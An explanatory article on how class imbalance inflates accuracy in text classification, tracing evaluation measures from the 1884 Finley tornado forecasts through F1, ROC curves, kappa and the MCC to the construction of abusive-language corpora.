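# Class imbalance in text classification benchmarks and how it inflates reported accuracy

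## How a classifier can score well by always predicting the commonest label

Text classification is the task of giving each text a label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam for emails, or hateful or harmless for social media posts. Researchers usually build systems for this with supervised machine learning, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes as learning from texts that people have already labelled by hand. Those texts form the training set. Researchers then run the trained program, called a classifier, on a separate set of labelled texts, the test set, and compare its labels with the human ones. A benchmark is a dataset that many groups share for this purpose so that they can compare their scores.

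Labels (or classes) seldom have equal numbers of examples, and this unevenness is called class imbalance. The label with the most examples is the majority class, and a label with few examples is a minority class. Henning, Beluch and colleagues (2022) write in *A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance* that labels in language tasks are almost always unevenly distributed. They set no general cut-off for a minority class because the right threshold depends on the task and the dataset.

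Two measures of class imbalance are prevalence, the share of all examples that carry the label of interest, and the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. If 70 of the 1,000 posts in a test set are hateful, the prevalence of hate is 7% and the imbalance ratio is 930 divided by 70, or about 13.

If 930 of 1,000 posts are harmless, a classifier that labels every post harmless is 93% accurate without using their text. This score is called the majority-class baseline. The effect is larger for rarer labels. Stanford NLP's textbook chapter *Evaluation of text classification* gives the example of a topic that covers 1% of documents, where a classifier that always answers "no" is 99% accurate.

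### The confusion matrix and accuracy

Suppose two classifiers label the 1,000 posts. Classifier A labels every post harmless. Classifier B flags 110 posts as hateful, and 50 of those really are. A confusion matrix is a table that sets true labels against predicted labels and counts each combination. Here are the matrices for A and B, side by side:

| True label | A predicts hateful | A predicts harmless | B predicts hateful | B predicts harmless |
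|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful (70 posts) | 0 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Harmless (930 posts) | 0 | 930 | 60 | 870 |

With hateful as the positive class, B has 50 true positives, 20 false negatives (misses), 60 false positives (false alarms) and 870 true negatives. Accuracy is the number of true positives and true negatives divided by the total number of examples, so B's accuracy is 920 out of 1,000, or 92.0%. A labels every example "not hateful" and finds none of the 70 hateful ones, but its accuracy is higher, at 930 out of 1,000, or 93.0%.

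The reason becomes clear once accuracy is split by class. Recall is the share of a class's examples that the classifier finds. B's recall is 50/70, or 0.71, on hateful posts and 870/930, or 0.94, on harmless ones. The true positives, as a share of all posts, equal the prevalence times the recall on the positive class, and the same goes for the true negatives and the negative class. Hence:

accuracy = prevalence × recall on the positive class + (1 − prevalence) × recall on the negative class

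Accuracy is the average of the recall on each class, weighted by that class's share of the data. In a dataset where 7% of posts are hateful and the rest are harmless, classifier A labels every post harmless and has an accuracy of 0.07 × 0 + 0.93 × 1 = 0.93. Classifier B correctly labels 71.4% of the hateful posts and 93.5% of the harmless ones, so its accuracy is 0.07 × 0.714 + 0.93 × 0.935 = 0.05 + 0.87 = 0.92. Compared with A, B gains five points of accuracy by detecting hateful posts and loses six by flagging harmless ones. One point of recall on harmless posts adds about 13 times as much accuracy as one point on hateful posts, because harmless posts outnumber hateful ones by about 13 to 1 (the imbalance ratio).

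Compared with the majority-class baseline, a classifier labels one more post correctly for each correct flag and one fewer for each false alarm. It therefore beats the baseline on accuracy only if more than half of its flags are correct. Classifier B has 50 correct flags and 60 false alarms, so it labels ten fewer posts correctly than the baseline.

The same formula makes accuracy hard to compare between datasets. If B kept its two recalls on a test set with 200 hateful posts in 1,000, its accuracy would drop to 89.1%. The majority-class baseline would drop further, to 80.0%, so B would now be nine points ahead of it.

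Accuracy can still be the right measure. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (Grandini, Bagli and Visani, 2020) recommends it when each individual case matters equally and the classes do not matter in themselves. If a missed hateful post is exactly as bad as a false alarm, A is the better classifier, with 70 errors to B's 80. But people build hate speech detectors to find hate speech, as Henning and colleagues point out, and few would choose A for that.

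Grandini and colleagues also work through a matrix with four classes and 1,550 cases. The classifier gets only 5 of the 62 cases in the smallest class right but still has an accuracy of 0.689. Labelling all 62 correctly would have raised its accuracy by less than four percentage points.

Accuracy is still the usual metric. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) used a language model to list the metrics in conference papers on two-class classifiers. About 55.8% of these papers at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, used accuracy, as did about 61.3% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. No other metric reached 25%.

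### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of examples assigned to a class that actually belong to it. B flags 110 posts as hateful and 50 of them are, so its precision on hate is 0.45, and slightly more than half of its flags are mistakes. Its recall on hate is 0.71, which means it misses 29% of the hateful posts.

F1 combines precision and recall in a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

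F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.56 for B's hateful class. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average is. Grandini and colleagues compare a model with 80% precision and 80% recall to one with 60% precision and 100% recall. The ordinary average is 80% for both, but F1 is 80% for the first and 75% for the second. Classifier A flags nothing, so its precision on the hateful class is zero divided by zero. This is usually counted as 0, which makes its F1 0 as well.

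The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, so B's 870 correctly labelled harmless posts cannot raise its score on hate. But each class has its own F1, and with harmless as the positive class, A is ahead again, with 0.964 to B's 0.956. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which class it is for.

### Averages over classes

Researchers usually want one number for the whole test set, and they have three common ways to get it. The macro average is the plain mean of the scores of all classes, so each class counts equally. The weighted average counts each class in proportion to its size. The micro average pools the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes before it computes anything. For A and B the results are these:

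| Score | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.0% | 92.0% |
| Precision on hate | 0 (by convention) | 0.45 |
| Recall on hate | 0 | 0.71 |
| F1 on hate | 0 | 0.56 |
| F1 on harmless | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Micro F1 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Macro F1 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

Micro F1 equals accuracy when each text has exactly one true label and gets exactly one predicted label. Every mistake is then a false positive for the predicted class and a false negative for the true class, so the total false positives and total false negatives across all classes both equal the number of mistakes. Micro precision and micro recall are therefore both the number of correct predictions divided by the number of texts, which is accuracy. Micro F1 is their harmonic mean, so it equals accuracy too. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) sets out the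 proof. Reporting micro F1 instead of accuracy on such a dataset does not correct for class imbalance.

Micro F1 and accuracy can differ when a text may have several labels or none. In the Stanford NLP chapter's example, two yes-or-no classifiers together produce 100 true positives, 20 false positives, 20 false negatives and 1,860 true negatives. Their pooled accuracy is 98%, but their micro F1 is only 0.83 because it leaves out the 1,860 easy true negatives.

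With more than two classes, a micro average can still hide poor performance on one of them. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which a classifier gets 80 of 100 cases right, for a micro F1 of 80.0%, but finds only half of the cases in one class. The macro average of the recalls is 74.4%.

Weighted F1 ranks B ahead of A, but it still gives 0.90 to a classifier that always predicts the most common label. Opitz groups it with accuracy, finds no clear reason to prefer it, and shows that it can rise when a classifier makes an additional mistake. *Enhancing Structured Meaning Representations with Aspect Classification* (2026), a study of automatic labels for how sentences present events, reports weighted and macro F1 on data with two dominant labels. The majority class skewed the weighted scores, while the lower macro scores reflected the poor results on most categories.

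Macro F1 separates A from B most clearly of the averages in the table, but Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under that name. The first averages the F1 scores of the classes. The second averages precision over the classes, averages recall over the classes, and takes the harmonic mean of the two. For B the formulas give 0.76 and 0.77, but the difference can reach 0.5 when a classifier's mistakes all run in one direction. In one such example from the paper, a classifier mislabels 10,000 of 10,200 cases, and the first formula gives 0.02 while the second gives 0.50. Opitz and Burst recommend the first formula, and "macro F1" refers to it from here on.

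Readers often cannot tell which formula a paper used. Opitz reviewed the overview papers of 42 shared tasks, competitions in which many teams work on one dataset, and only 23.8% of the papers gave one.

Macro F1 needs a baseline too. Opitz proves that a classifier whose guesses don't depend on the text has an expected macro F1 of at most 1 divided by the number of classes, or 0.5 for two classes. A's 0.48 is close to that maximum, but a reader who assumes the baseline is 0 might think A is halfway to a working system. Other measures, such as balanced accuracy, kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient, give every classifier that ignores the text the same known score.

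### Why training drifts towards classifier A

Ordinary training leads towards classifier A, even though nobody sets out to build it. A classifier typically outputs a probability for each label and picks the most likely one. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce a number called the loss. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to each text's correct label, summed over all the training texts. Each text adds one term to the sum, so the 930 harmless posts contribute 930 terms and the 70 hateful posts contribute 70.

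A classifier that has learned nothing about language might give every post the same probability p of being hateful. Its loss on the 1,000 posts is −70 ln p − 930 ln(1 − p). This is 693 at p = 0.5 and reaches its minimum of 254 at p = 0.07, the share of posts that are hateful. The classifier can therefore cut its loss by almost two thirds just by matching the class shares. It then gives every post a 0.93 probability of being harmless and, because it picks the more likely label, labels them all harmless.

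With further training, the classifier learns which words go with hate, but those words have to outweigh the much larger share of harmless posts. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that Jurafsky and Martin describe, makes this easy to see because it multiplies each class's share of the training set by the probability of the text's words given that class. Suppose 70 of every 1,000 training posts are hateful, and a word is ten times as common in hateful posts as in harmless ones. The odds that a post with this word, and no other clue, is hateful are 10 × 70/930, or about 0.75 to 1. That is a probability of 43%, so the classifier still picks harmless. The evidence has to favour hate by more than about 13 to 1 before the label changes.

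Predicting the most common label is sensible if the goal is to make as few errors as possible. *Cost-Sensitive BERT for Generalisable Sentence Classification with Imbalanced Data* (2020) reports that models trained to minimise errors on skewed data predict the majority class more often, and warns that their high accuracy can mislead. Having few examples of a class makes the problem worse. Henning and colleagues cite an experiment on recognising names in text, where each majority class had thousands of examples. The model needed at least 25 examples of a class to predict it at all, and about 100 to predict it with some accuracy.

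A language model can also favor the most common label without being trained on the task. In few-shot prompting, the model sees solved examples before each new case. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) tested this on 7,032 reasoning steps, each of which a model had to judge correct or incorrect. Between 66% and 95% of the solved examples were correct steps, and most of the test cases were too. Qwen3.5-27B reached 84.85% accuracy, but its average recall across the two classes was 69.07%, where always giving the same answer would score 50%.

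### What "inflated" means here

Because 930 of the 1,000 posts are harmless, a classifier that labels every post harmless is 93.0% accurate. A reader who doesn't know this may compare the score with a coin toss and find it impressive. "Inflated" here describes a score that looks far above chance because nobody stated the baseline. The score may still be calculated correctly, without anyone having cheated.

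Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, re-examined Tabula-8B, a language model that reads table rows as text and predicts a missing column. On a stroke-prediction dataset, it was 94.9% accurate, the same as a baseline that always predicts the most common label. On a set of Uber data, it scored 84.5%, against 93.2% for the baseline. Its average accuracy across 165 datasets was 63.4%, against 48.7% for the baseline, but it did no better than the baseline on 65 of them.

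Most of the improvement came from tasks where the model had to place a number in one of four roughly equal groups, which made the majority-class baseline low. The median gain was 32.6 points on those tasks, 2.5 points on two-class tasks, and slightly negative on other multi-class tasks. Gorla and Puduppully also surveyed five earlier papers on such models, and none of them reported the majority-class baseline. The datasets are tables rather than prose, but the arithmetic is the same for text classification.

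*Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) reports that always choosing the most common label gives a baseline accuracy of 0.549 on its 253 test items from Japanese investor relations. It treats a model that scores below this as less useful than the trivial rule. It also shows that a score just above the baseline can mean little on a small test set. With 253 items, an accuracy of 0.56 has a 95% interval from 0.498 to 0.620, which includes the baseline.

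## 1884 to the early 2000s: accuracy is found wanting and other measures are adopted

People argued over the majority-class baseline long before computers labelled any text. In the spring of 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, ran an experimental programme of tornado forecasts, a story that Murphy tells in *The Finley Affair* (1996). Twice a day Finley worked from weather maps and marked each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually for a period of eight hours. The programme ran from March to May and produced 2,803 forecasts. If "favourable" counts as a forecast of a tornado, which is how Finley scored it, the results are these:

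| Forecast | Tornado occurred | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley published the percentage of correct forecasts, which comes to 96.6% over the three months, and made no particular claims about it. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time. Gilbert called the method a "serious fallacy" because it treated predicting a tornado and predicting none as equally difficult, although tornadoes were very rare.

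Like classifier B in the opening example, Finley had more false alarms (72) than correct warnings (28), so he made 44 more mistakes than someone who never warned of a tornado would have made. His forecasts were still informative, because a tornado followed 28% of his warnings and less than 1% of his forecasts of no tornado.

### Six ways to score one table

Gilbert's first remedy was to leave out the 2,680 easy cases, in which no tornado was forecast and none occurred. His "ratio of verification" divides the number of correct tornado forecasts by the number of occasions on which a tornado was forecast or occurred, which gives 28/(28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228. If v is this ratio, F1 is 2v/(1 + v), so the two measures always rank forecasters in the same order. Finley's F1 on tornadoes is 0.37. Gilbert also saw that the ratio depends on how common the event is, a weakness that F1 shares. For Finley's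 forecasts of no tornado, the ratio is 0.966.

The second remedy was a correction for chance. If Finley had scattered 100 warnings at random over the 2,803 occasions, about 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 would have coincided with a tornado. Gilbert subtracted these chance hits from the ratio's numerator and denominator and got 26.2/121.2 = 0.216. This "ratio of success" is 0 for a forecaster who does no better than chance, and it has the same value whether the event is a tornado or the absence of one.

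In November 1884 the logician and philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different measure in *Science*. Suppose an infallible forecaster handles a share i of the periods, and someone who warns at random, with probability q, handles the rest. Warnings are then given for a share i + (1 − i)q of the tornadoes and (1 − i)q of the periods without one. Peirce's measure of success was i, the difference between these shares. Finley warned of 54.9% of the tornadoes and gave false alarms in 2.6% of the periods without one, so i is 0.523.

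M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician, added two more measures. The first, published in 1885, multiplies Peirce's score by the difference between the share of tornado forecasts that were followed by a tornado (0.280) and the share of no-tornado forecasts that were followed by one (0.009). For Finley's forecasts, this gives 0.523 × 0.271 = 0.142. The second, from 1888, applies Gilbert's correction for luck to Finley's percentage and gives 0.355.

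A forecaster who never warns beats Finley on the share of correct forecasts but scores 0 on all the later measures except Doolittle's of 1885, which is undefined in that case:

| Measure | Finley | Never forecasting a tornado | Later names or equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's share correct | 0.966 | 0.982 | Accuracy |
| Gilbert's ratio of verification | 0.228 | 0 | Threat score, critical success index |
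| Gilbert's ratio of success | 0.216 | 0 | Gilbert skill score |
| Peirce's measure | 0.523 | 0 | True skill statistic; 2 × balanced accuracy − 1 |
| Doolittle's measure of 1885 | 0.142 | 0/0 | Square of the MCC |
| Doolittle's measure of 1888 | 0.355 | 0 | Heidke skill score; kappa for two classes |

Finley's results range from 0.14 to 0.97 depending on the formula, and a score is easy to misread even when the full table is available. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a web page from an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives an odds ratio of about 45 and interprets it as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be correct. But 72 of the 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms. The odds ratio divides the odds of a tornado after a tornado forecast (28 to 72) by the odds of one after a forecast of no tornado (23 to 2,680).

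Doolittle wrote of the 1888 measure that "it is not maintained that it has any scientific value". Doolittle thought it was a mistake to average the success rates of two different kinds of prediction at all, and that correcting for chance only made the mistake harder to see. Wladimir Köppen, who wrote about the verification methods of the German marine weather service, went further in 1893. He thought no single number could express the value of a forecast, and preferred to print the whole table, with the percentage of each kind of weather that followed each kind of forecast.

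Other contributors tied the score to the purpose of the forecasts. H. H. Clayton argued in 1889 that forecasts have value only to the extent that they beat what anyone familiar with the local climate could have predicted. In today's terms, he was asking for the baseline to be reported. In 1890 Nichols, writing on the economic value of forecasts, observed that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might not justify an ordinary weather forecast, because more is at stake with a tornado.

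Murphy found that later generations mostly overlooked this work. Meteorologists reinvented Gilbert's first ratio in 1949 and again in 1975, and they reinvented Peirce's measure at least twice. Doolittle's 1888 formula is named after Heidke, who published it in 1926. Murphy, a specialist in forecast verification, had not known that Doolittle published it first before writing the history.

### News topics and the trivial rejector

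The main benchmark for text classification in the 1990s was Reuters-21578, a collection of 21,578 stories from the Reuters newswire in 1987. Human indexers had assigned the stories to mostly economic topics. A story could have several topics or none, so researchers usually trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each topic. In the usual test set of 3,299 stories, 56 (1.7%) were about corn, almost the same as the 1.8% of Finley's occasions on which a tornado occurred.

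Corn was one of the ten largest topics. Stanford NLP counts 118 topics and an average of 1.24 topics per labelled story, so the average topic applies to about 1% of those stories. The largest topic, company earnings, covers 30% of the 9,603 training stories, and the second, acquisitions, covers 17%. None of the others reaches 6%, and some have only about ten training examples.

Researchers called a classifier that rejects every topic for every story the "trivial rejector". Across all 118 topics, it is wrong on only about 1% of its yes-or-no decisions for labelled stories, and a classifier that tries to find the topics can easily make more errors. Accuracy can also mislead developers before the final test, when they tune a classifier by trying different settings on held-out data. If they keep the most accurate settings, they may end up with a classifier that behaves much like the trivial rejector.

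Accuracy also hides the differences between classifiers that do work. Researchers often reported a break-even point, the value of precision and recall when the threshold for accepting a story is set so that the two are equal. For the corn topic, Stanford NLP lists published break-even points of 65% for naive Bayes and 90% for a support vector machine, a method that separates the two classes by the widest possible gap. At 65%, a classifier misses about 20 of the 56 corn stories and raises about 20 false alarms. That is about 39 mistakes in 3,299 stories, or an accuracy of 98.8%. At 90%, it makes about 11 mistakes and its accuracy is 99.7%, so a 25-point difference in break-even point becomes less than one point of accuracy. The trivial rejector's accuracy is 98.3%.

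Researchers in text categorisation had therefore mostly stopped using accuracy by the end of the 1990s. They adopted precision and recall from information retrieval, where researchers had long dealt with queries that match only a few documents in a large collection. Each is easy to maximise alone. For example, a classifier that accepts every document has perfect recall, but its precision equals the prevalence. So researchers combined the two measures, using F1, the break-even point or the average precision at eleven fixed levels of recall, an early relative of the average precision used in later tests on ordinary social media traffic. Stanford NLP considers accuracy suitable when the class makes up perhaps 10% to 20% of the documents or more, and recommends precision, recall and F1 for smaller classes.

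Large topics still influenced the scores after the change. Most papers pooled the decisions for all topics into a micro average, and the topics that supply most of the true positives dominate a micro-averaged F1. On 90 Reuters topics, naive Bayes had a micro F1 of 80% and a macro F1 of 47%, while the support vector machine had 89% and 60%. A nearest-neighbour method, which copies the labels of the most similar training stories, scored three points below the support vector machine on micro F1 and matched it on macro F1.

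Precision and F1 also depend on how many negative examples the test set contains, as the Reuters collection showed early on. One version had 6,746 test stories, 58% of which carried no topic label. These stories were negative examples for every topic, so they could produce false positives but never true positives. A nearest-neighbour classifier had a break-even point of 0.69 on this version and 0.85 on another that left out the unlabelled stories. The two versions also differed in their training stories and number of topics, so the unlabelled stories may not account for the whole gap. Even so, researchers who compared scores across versions were comparing test sets as well as methods.

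A different answer to the problem was to put a price on each kind of mistake, as Nichols had suggested for tornado warnings. If a classifier outputs a trustworthy probability, and correct decisions cost nothing, the cheapest policy is to say yes whenever the probability exceeds

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the probability threshold is one half, which maximises accuracy. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.1. Organisers of text filtering competitions weighted errors in this way for years. But the weights differ from one application to the next, and two systems are comparable only if their developers used the same ones.

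### ROC curves and the case against accuracy

Outside text categorisation, most machine-learning researchers went on comparing classifiers by accuracy. Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998) criticised this practice in *The Case against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms* (an induction algorithm learns a classifier from examples). They argued that accuracy is the right measure only if all mistakes are equally serious and the classes have the same shares in the test set as they will have in use. Researchers who download a benchmark dataset seldom know whether either condition holds.

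Their alternative was the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve, which comes from signal detection theory, the study of how to tell signals from noise. A classifier that gives each text a score can flag few texts or many, depending on the threshold. For every threshold, the ROC curve plots the recall on the positive class against the false-alarm rate (the share of negative examples that the classifier flags). Classifier A, which flags nothing, is at the corner where both are 0. Classifier B has a recall of 0.714 and a false-alarm rate of 0.065.

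The plot makes it possible to see when accuracy would prefer one point to another. With equal costs, a move to a higher false-alarm rate pays off only if recall rises by more than

(1 − prevalence) / prevalence

times as much. For two classes in which the positive one is rarer, this is the imbalance ratio. When 7% of posts are hateful the required ratio is 13.3, and the step from A to B offers only 0.714/0.065, or about 11, so A has the higher accuracy. When 20% are hateful the required ratio is 4, and B wins easily. Unequal costs change the requirement in the same way: if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio halves, and B is the better classifier even at 7%.

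A ranking by accuracy would be safe if one classifier's ROC curve lay above all the others along its whole length, because that classifier would be at least as good at any prevalence and any ratio of error costs. Provost and colleagues drew the curves for standard algorithms on standard benchmark datasets, and on most of them no algorithm was ahead everywhere. The best algorithm therefore depended on the prevalence and error costs where it would be used, which a table of accuracies did not show.

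Many researchers summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. The opening example has 70 × 930 = 65,100 pairs of one hateful and one harmless post, and the area is the share of those pairs that the classifier puts in the right order. A classifier that gives every post the same score has an area of 0.5, whatever the prevalence.

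The area under the curve omits some of the curve's useful information. When two curves cross, the one with the larger area may be lower in the region where the classifier has to operate. The area also doesn't measure precision. If only 7 of 1,000 posts were hateful and B kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, its position on the plot would stay the same, but it would flag about 5 posts correctly and 64 incorrectly.

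Accuracy remained common despite the criticism. About a decade after the 1998 paper, Japkowicz, a computer scientist who studies how classifiers are evaluated, wrote that most experimenters began by choosing a metric, "often accuracy".

### Balanced accuracy, kappa and the MCC

The area under the ROC curve needs a score for every text, but three other measures need only the four counts in the confusion matrix. Versions of all three date from the 1880s.

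Balanced accuracy is the mean of the recalls of all classes. For two classes:

balanced accuracy = (recall on the positive class + recall on the negative class) / 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls on the two classes, so the majority class does not dominate it as it does ordinary accuracy. A classifier that ignores the text and flags a fixed share of posts at random scores 0.5 on average, because any recall it gains on one class it loses on the other. Classifier A scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, and classifier B scores (0.714 + 0.935)/2 = 0.82. Doubling the score and subtracting 1 gives Peirce's measure, which is 0 for A and 0.65 for B.

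The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to measure how far two people agree when they sort the same cases into categories. Some agreement is luck, and kappa takes it out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To evaluate a classifier with kappa, researchers treat the human labels as one judge and the classifier as the other, so observed agreement is accuracy. Chance agreement is the accuracy expected if the classifier flagged the same number of posts at random. B flags 11% of all posts, and 7% of all posts are hateful, so chance agreement is 0.11 × 0.07 + 0.89 × 0.93 = 0.835. B's kappa is (0.920 − 0.835)/(1 − 0.835) = 0.51. For A, observed and chance agreement are both 0.93, so kappa is 0.

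The biochemist Brian Matthews proposed the third measure in 1975 to compare methods of predicting protein structure. The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the ordinary correlation between the true and the predicted labels when each is written as 0 or 1. With TP, TN, FP and FN for the true and false positives and negatives:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

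The MCC runs from −1, when every label is wrong, to 1, when every label is right. For B the numerator is 50 × 870 − 60 × 20 = 42,300 and the denominator is about 79,800, which gives 0.53. A makes no positive predictions, so its numerator and denominator are both 0. By convention its MCC is then 0, the same as for random guessing.

| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B | Score for ignoring the text |
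|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.93 | 0.92 | Depends on prevalence |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
| MCC | 0 (by convention) | 0.53 | 0 |

B scores clearly higher on all three measures. They can rank two classifiers differently when both use the text, and researchers have argued for years over which to trust.

### The dispute over the MCC

Davide Chicco and Giuseppe Jurman made the best-known case for the MCC in a 2020 paper that compared it with accuracy and F1. Unlike F1, the MCC counts true negatives and stays the same when the two classes swap roles. Chicco and Jurman claim more broadly that a high MCC requires good results in all four cells of the confusion matrix, in proportion to the sizes of both classes.

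The second half of the argument, against balanced accuracy, is easiest to see if B meets test sets with different shares of hateful posts and keeps both its recalls:

| Hateful posts | Accuracy | Precision on hate | Balanced accuracy | Kappa | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 7% | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
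| 1% | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

In the bottom row, nine out of ten flags are false alarms. Balanced accuracy is still 0.82, but the MCC has dropped to 0.25. It follows from Doolittle's 1885 measure that the MCC is the geometric mean of two differences, one calculated from the recalls and one from the precisions, so poor precision on the rare class lowers it. Balanced accuracy stays high because it is calculated only from the recalls.

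Meteorologists know this weakness too. CAWCR notes that Peirce's score tends towards plain recall when the event is rare, because the huge number of correct negatives keeps the false-alarm rate close to 0. Suppose Finley had warned on 300 more occasions and caught 10 more tornadoes. Fewer than one in ten of his warnings would have been right, yet Peirce's score would have risen from 0.52 to 0.61. The MCC would have fallen from 0.38 to 0.23.

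Whether those extra warnings were a mistake depends on how much worse a missed tornado is than a false alarm. They catch 10 tornadoes and add 290 false alarms, or 29 for each tornado. Balanced accuracy counts one more tornado found as much as 2,752/51, or about 54, false alarms avoided. In the hate speech example the ratio is 13.3 to 1. Ordinary accuracy uses 1 to 1. Someone who knows how much harm each kind of error does can check whether either measure's ratio is close. For tornadoes, 54 to 1 may well be closer, but for a moderation team that reads every flagged post, balanced accuracy's ratio may be much too high.

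The same table can be used to argue against the MCC. B flags the same share of hateful posts and the same share of harmless posts in all four rows, yet its MCC ranges from 0.25 to 0.67. A reader who saw an MCC of 0.67 from one dataset and 0.25 from another would probably conclude that the second classifier was far worse. Qiuming Zhu made a similar objection in 2020, arguing that the MCC deteriorates on imbalanced data and is therefore a poor choice for it. The MCC does fall in this way, but the drop also reflects a real problem for users, who have to deal with many false alarms when only 1% of posts are hateful.

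Chicco and Jurman, now writing with Niklas Tötsch, accepted part of this in 2021. They still preferred the MCC in general, but said that Peirce's measure, which they call bookmaker informedness, can be more appropriate in some cases, such as when comparing classifiers across different datasets or when a dataset's prevalence does not represent the real one. The second case matters a great deal for abusive language. Researchers usually collect those corpora in ways that raise the share of abusive posts, so an MCC from such a corpus is specific to a prevalence the researchers created.

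Fewer researchers defend kappa as a score for classifiers. It is close to the MCC when a classifier flags about as many posts as there are positives, as B nearly does at 20% prevalence, and the gap grows as those two counts diverge. Rosario Delgado and Xavier-Andoni Tibau showed in 2019 that a worse classifier can get a higher kappa on imbalanced data, and they advised against using kappa to score classifiers.

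The choice of measure also affects which model researchers end up testing, as it did for those who tuned towards the trivial rejector. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets, and judged the results by accuracy, macro F1 and the MCC in turn. When they let training run to the end and then picked the version with the best validation score on the chosen measure, its test score was often at least as close to the best achievable as that of the version picked by validation loss. When they also used the validation score to decide when to stop training, the gap to the best achievable test score could be larger.

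## 2016 to 2018: the abusive-language corpora and the scores first reported on them

In 2016, researchers had few labelled posts for training abusive-language classifiers. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia, named only four open datasets. Teams built larger ones over the next two years, but they could not rely on random samples of ordinary posts, which contain very little abuse. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) put abusive tweets at between 0.1% and 3% of the total, depending on the label. At a rate of 1%, a team that wants 1,000 abusive examples has to pay people to read about 100,000 tweets. The teams therefore searched for abusive posts, and their search methods largely determined the class shares of each corpus.

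### Gathering and labelling the posts

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, first searched Twitter by hand for common slurs and terms about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities. From the results they picked out a few prolific users and words that often accompanied hate speech, including the hashtag of the Australian television show *My Kitchen Rules*, which drew sexist remarks about the women taking part. They then collected 136,052 tweets over two months using 17 search terms. They labelled 16,914 of these themselves, and an outside reviewer checked the labels. They found 3,383 sexist tweets, 1,972 racist ones and 11,559 that were neither, so about 32% of the corpus is abusive. Only nine users wrote all the racist tweets, which later caused problems for anyone testing a classifier on them.

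Waseem and Hovy deliberately left harmless tweets in the majority. They called hate speech "a real, but limited phenomenon" and wanted the data to be as realistic as possible. But their searches had already raised the share of abuse to ten times the highest rate that Founta and colleagues estimated for Twitter.

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online list of words and phrases that internet users have identified as hate speech. They found 33,458 people who had used these terms and downloaded those people's timelines, 85.4 million tweets in total. From the tweets that contained a listed term, they drew a random sample of about 25,000. At least three paid online workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither, and the majority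 vote decided the label.

The keyword search found swearing far more often than hate. Only 5% of the tweets got a hate speech label from most workers, and only 1.3% got one from all of them. Some tweets were in the sample only because Hatebase lists ordinary words such as "bird" and "charlie". *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification* (van Aken, Risch and colleagues, 2018) reports that the published file contains 19,190 offensive tweets, 1,430 hateful ones and 4,163 that are neither.

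The majority class in this corpus is itself a kind of abuse, and a classifier that labels every tweet "offensive" is 77.4% accurate. This matters most when researchers merge the hateful and offensive tweets into one positive class, as *Privacy-Preserving Online Content Moderation* (2022) does. The positive class then makes up 83% of the data. A classifier that flags every tweet has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 1, so its F1 on abuse is 0.91 even though it ignores the text. In the opening example, a classifier that ignored the text had a low F1 because hate was the rare class.

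Founta and colleagues tried to keep closer to ordinary Twitter traffic. They collected 32 million tweets from the public stream over eleven days in 2017 and removed spam, retweets and non-English tweets. They then drew 80,000 tweets, 87.5% at random and 12.5% from a "boosted" sample of tweets that had a strongly negative tone and at least one word from two lists of offensive terms. In trial rounds, workers could not reliably tell "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive" apart, so the team merged the three as "abusive" and kept "hateful", "spam" and "normal" as separate labels. Five workers judged each tweet. Of these judgments, 59% were normal, 22.5% spam, 11% abusive and 7.5% hateful.

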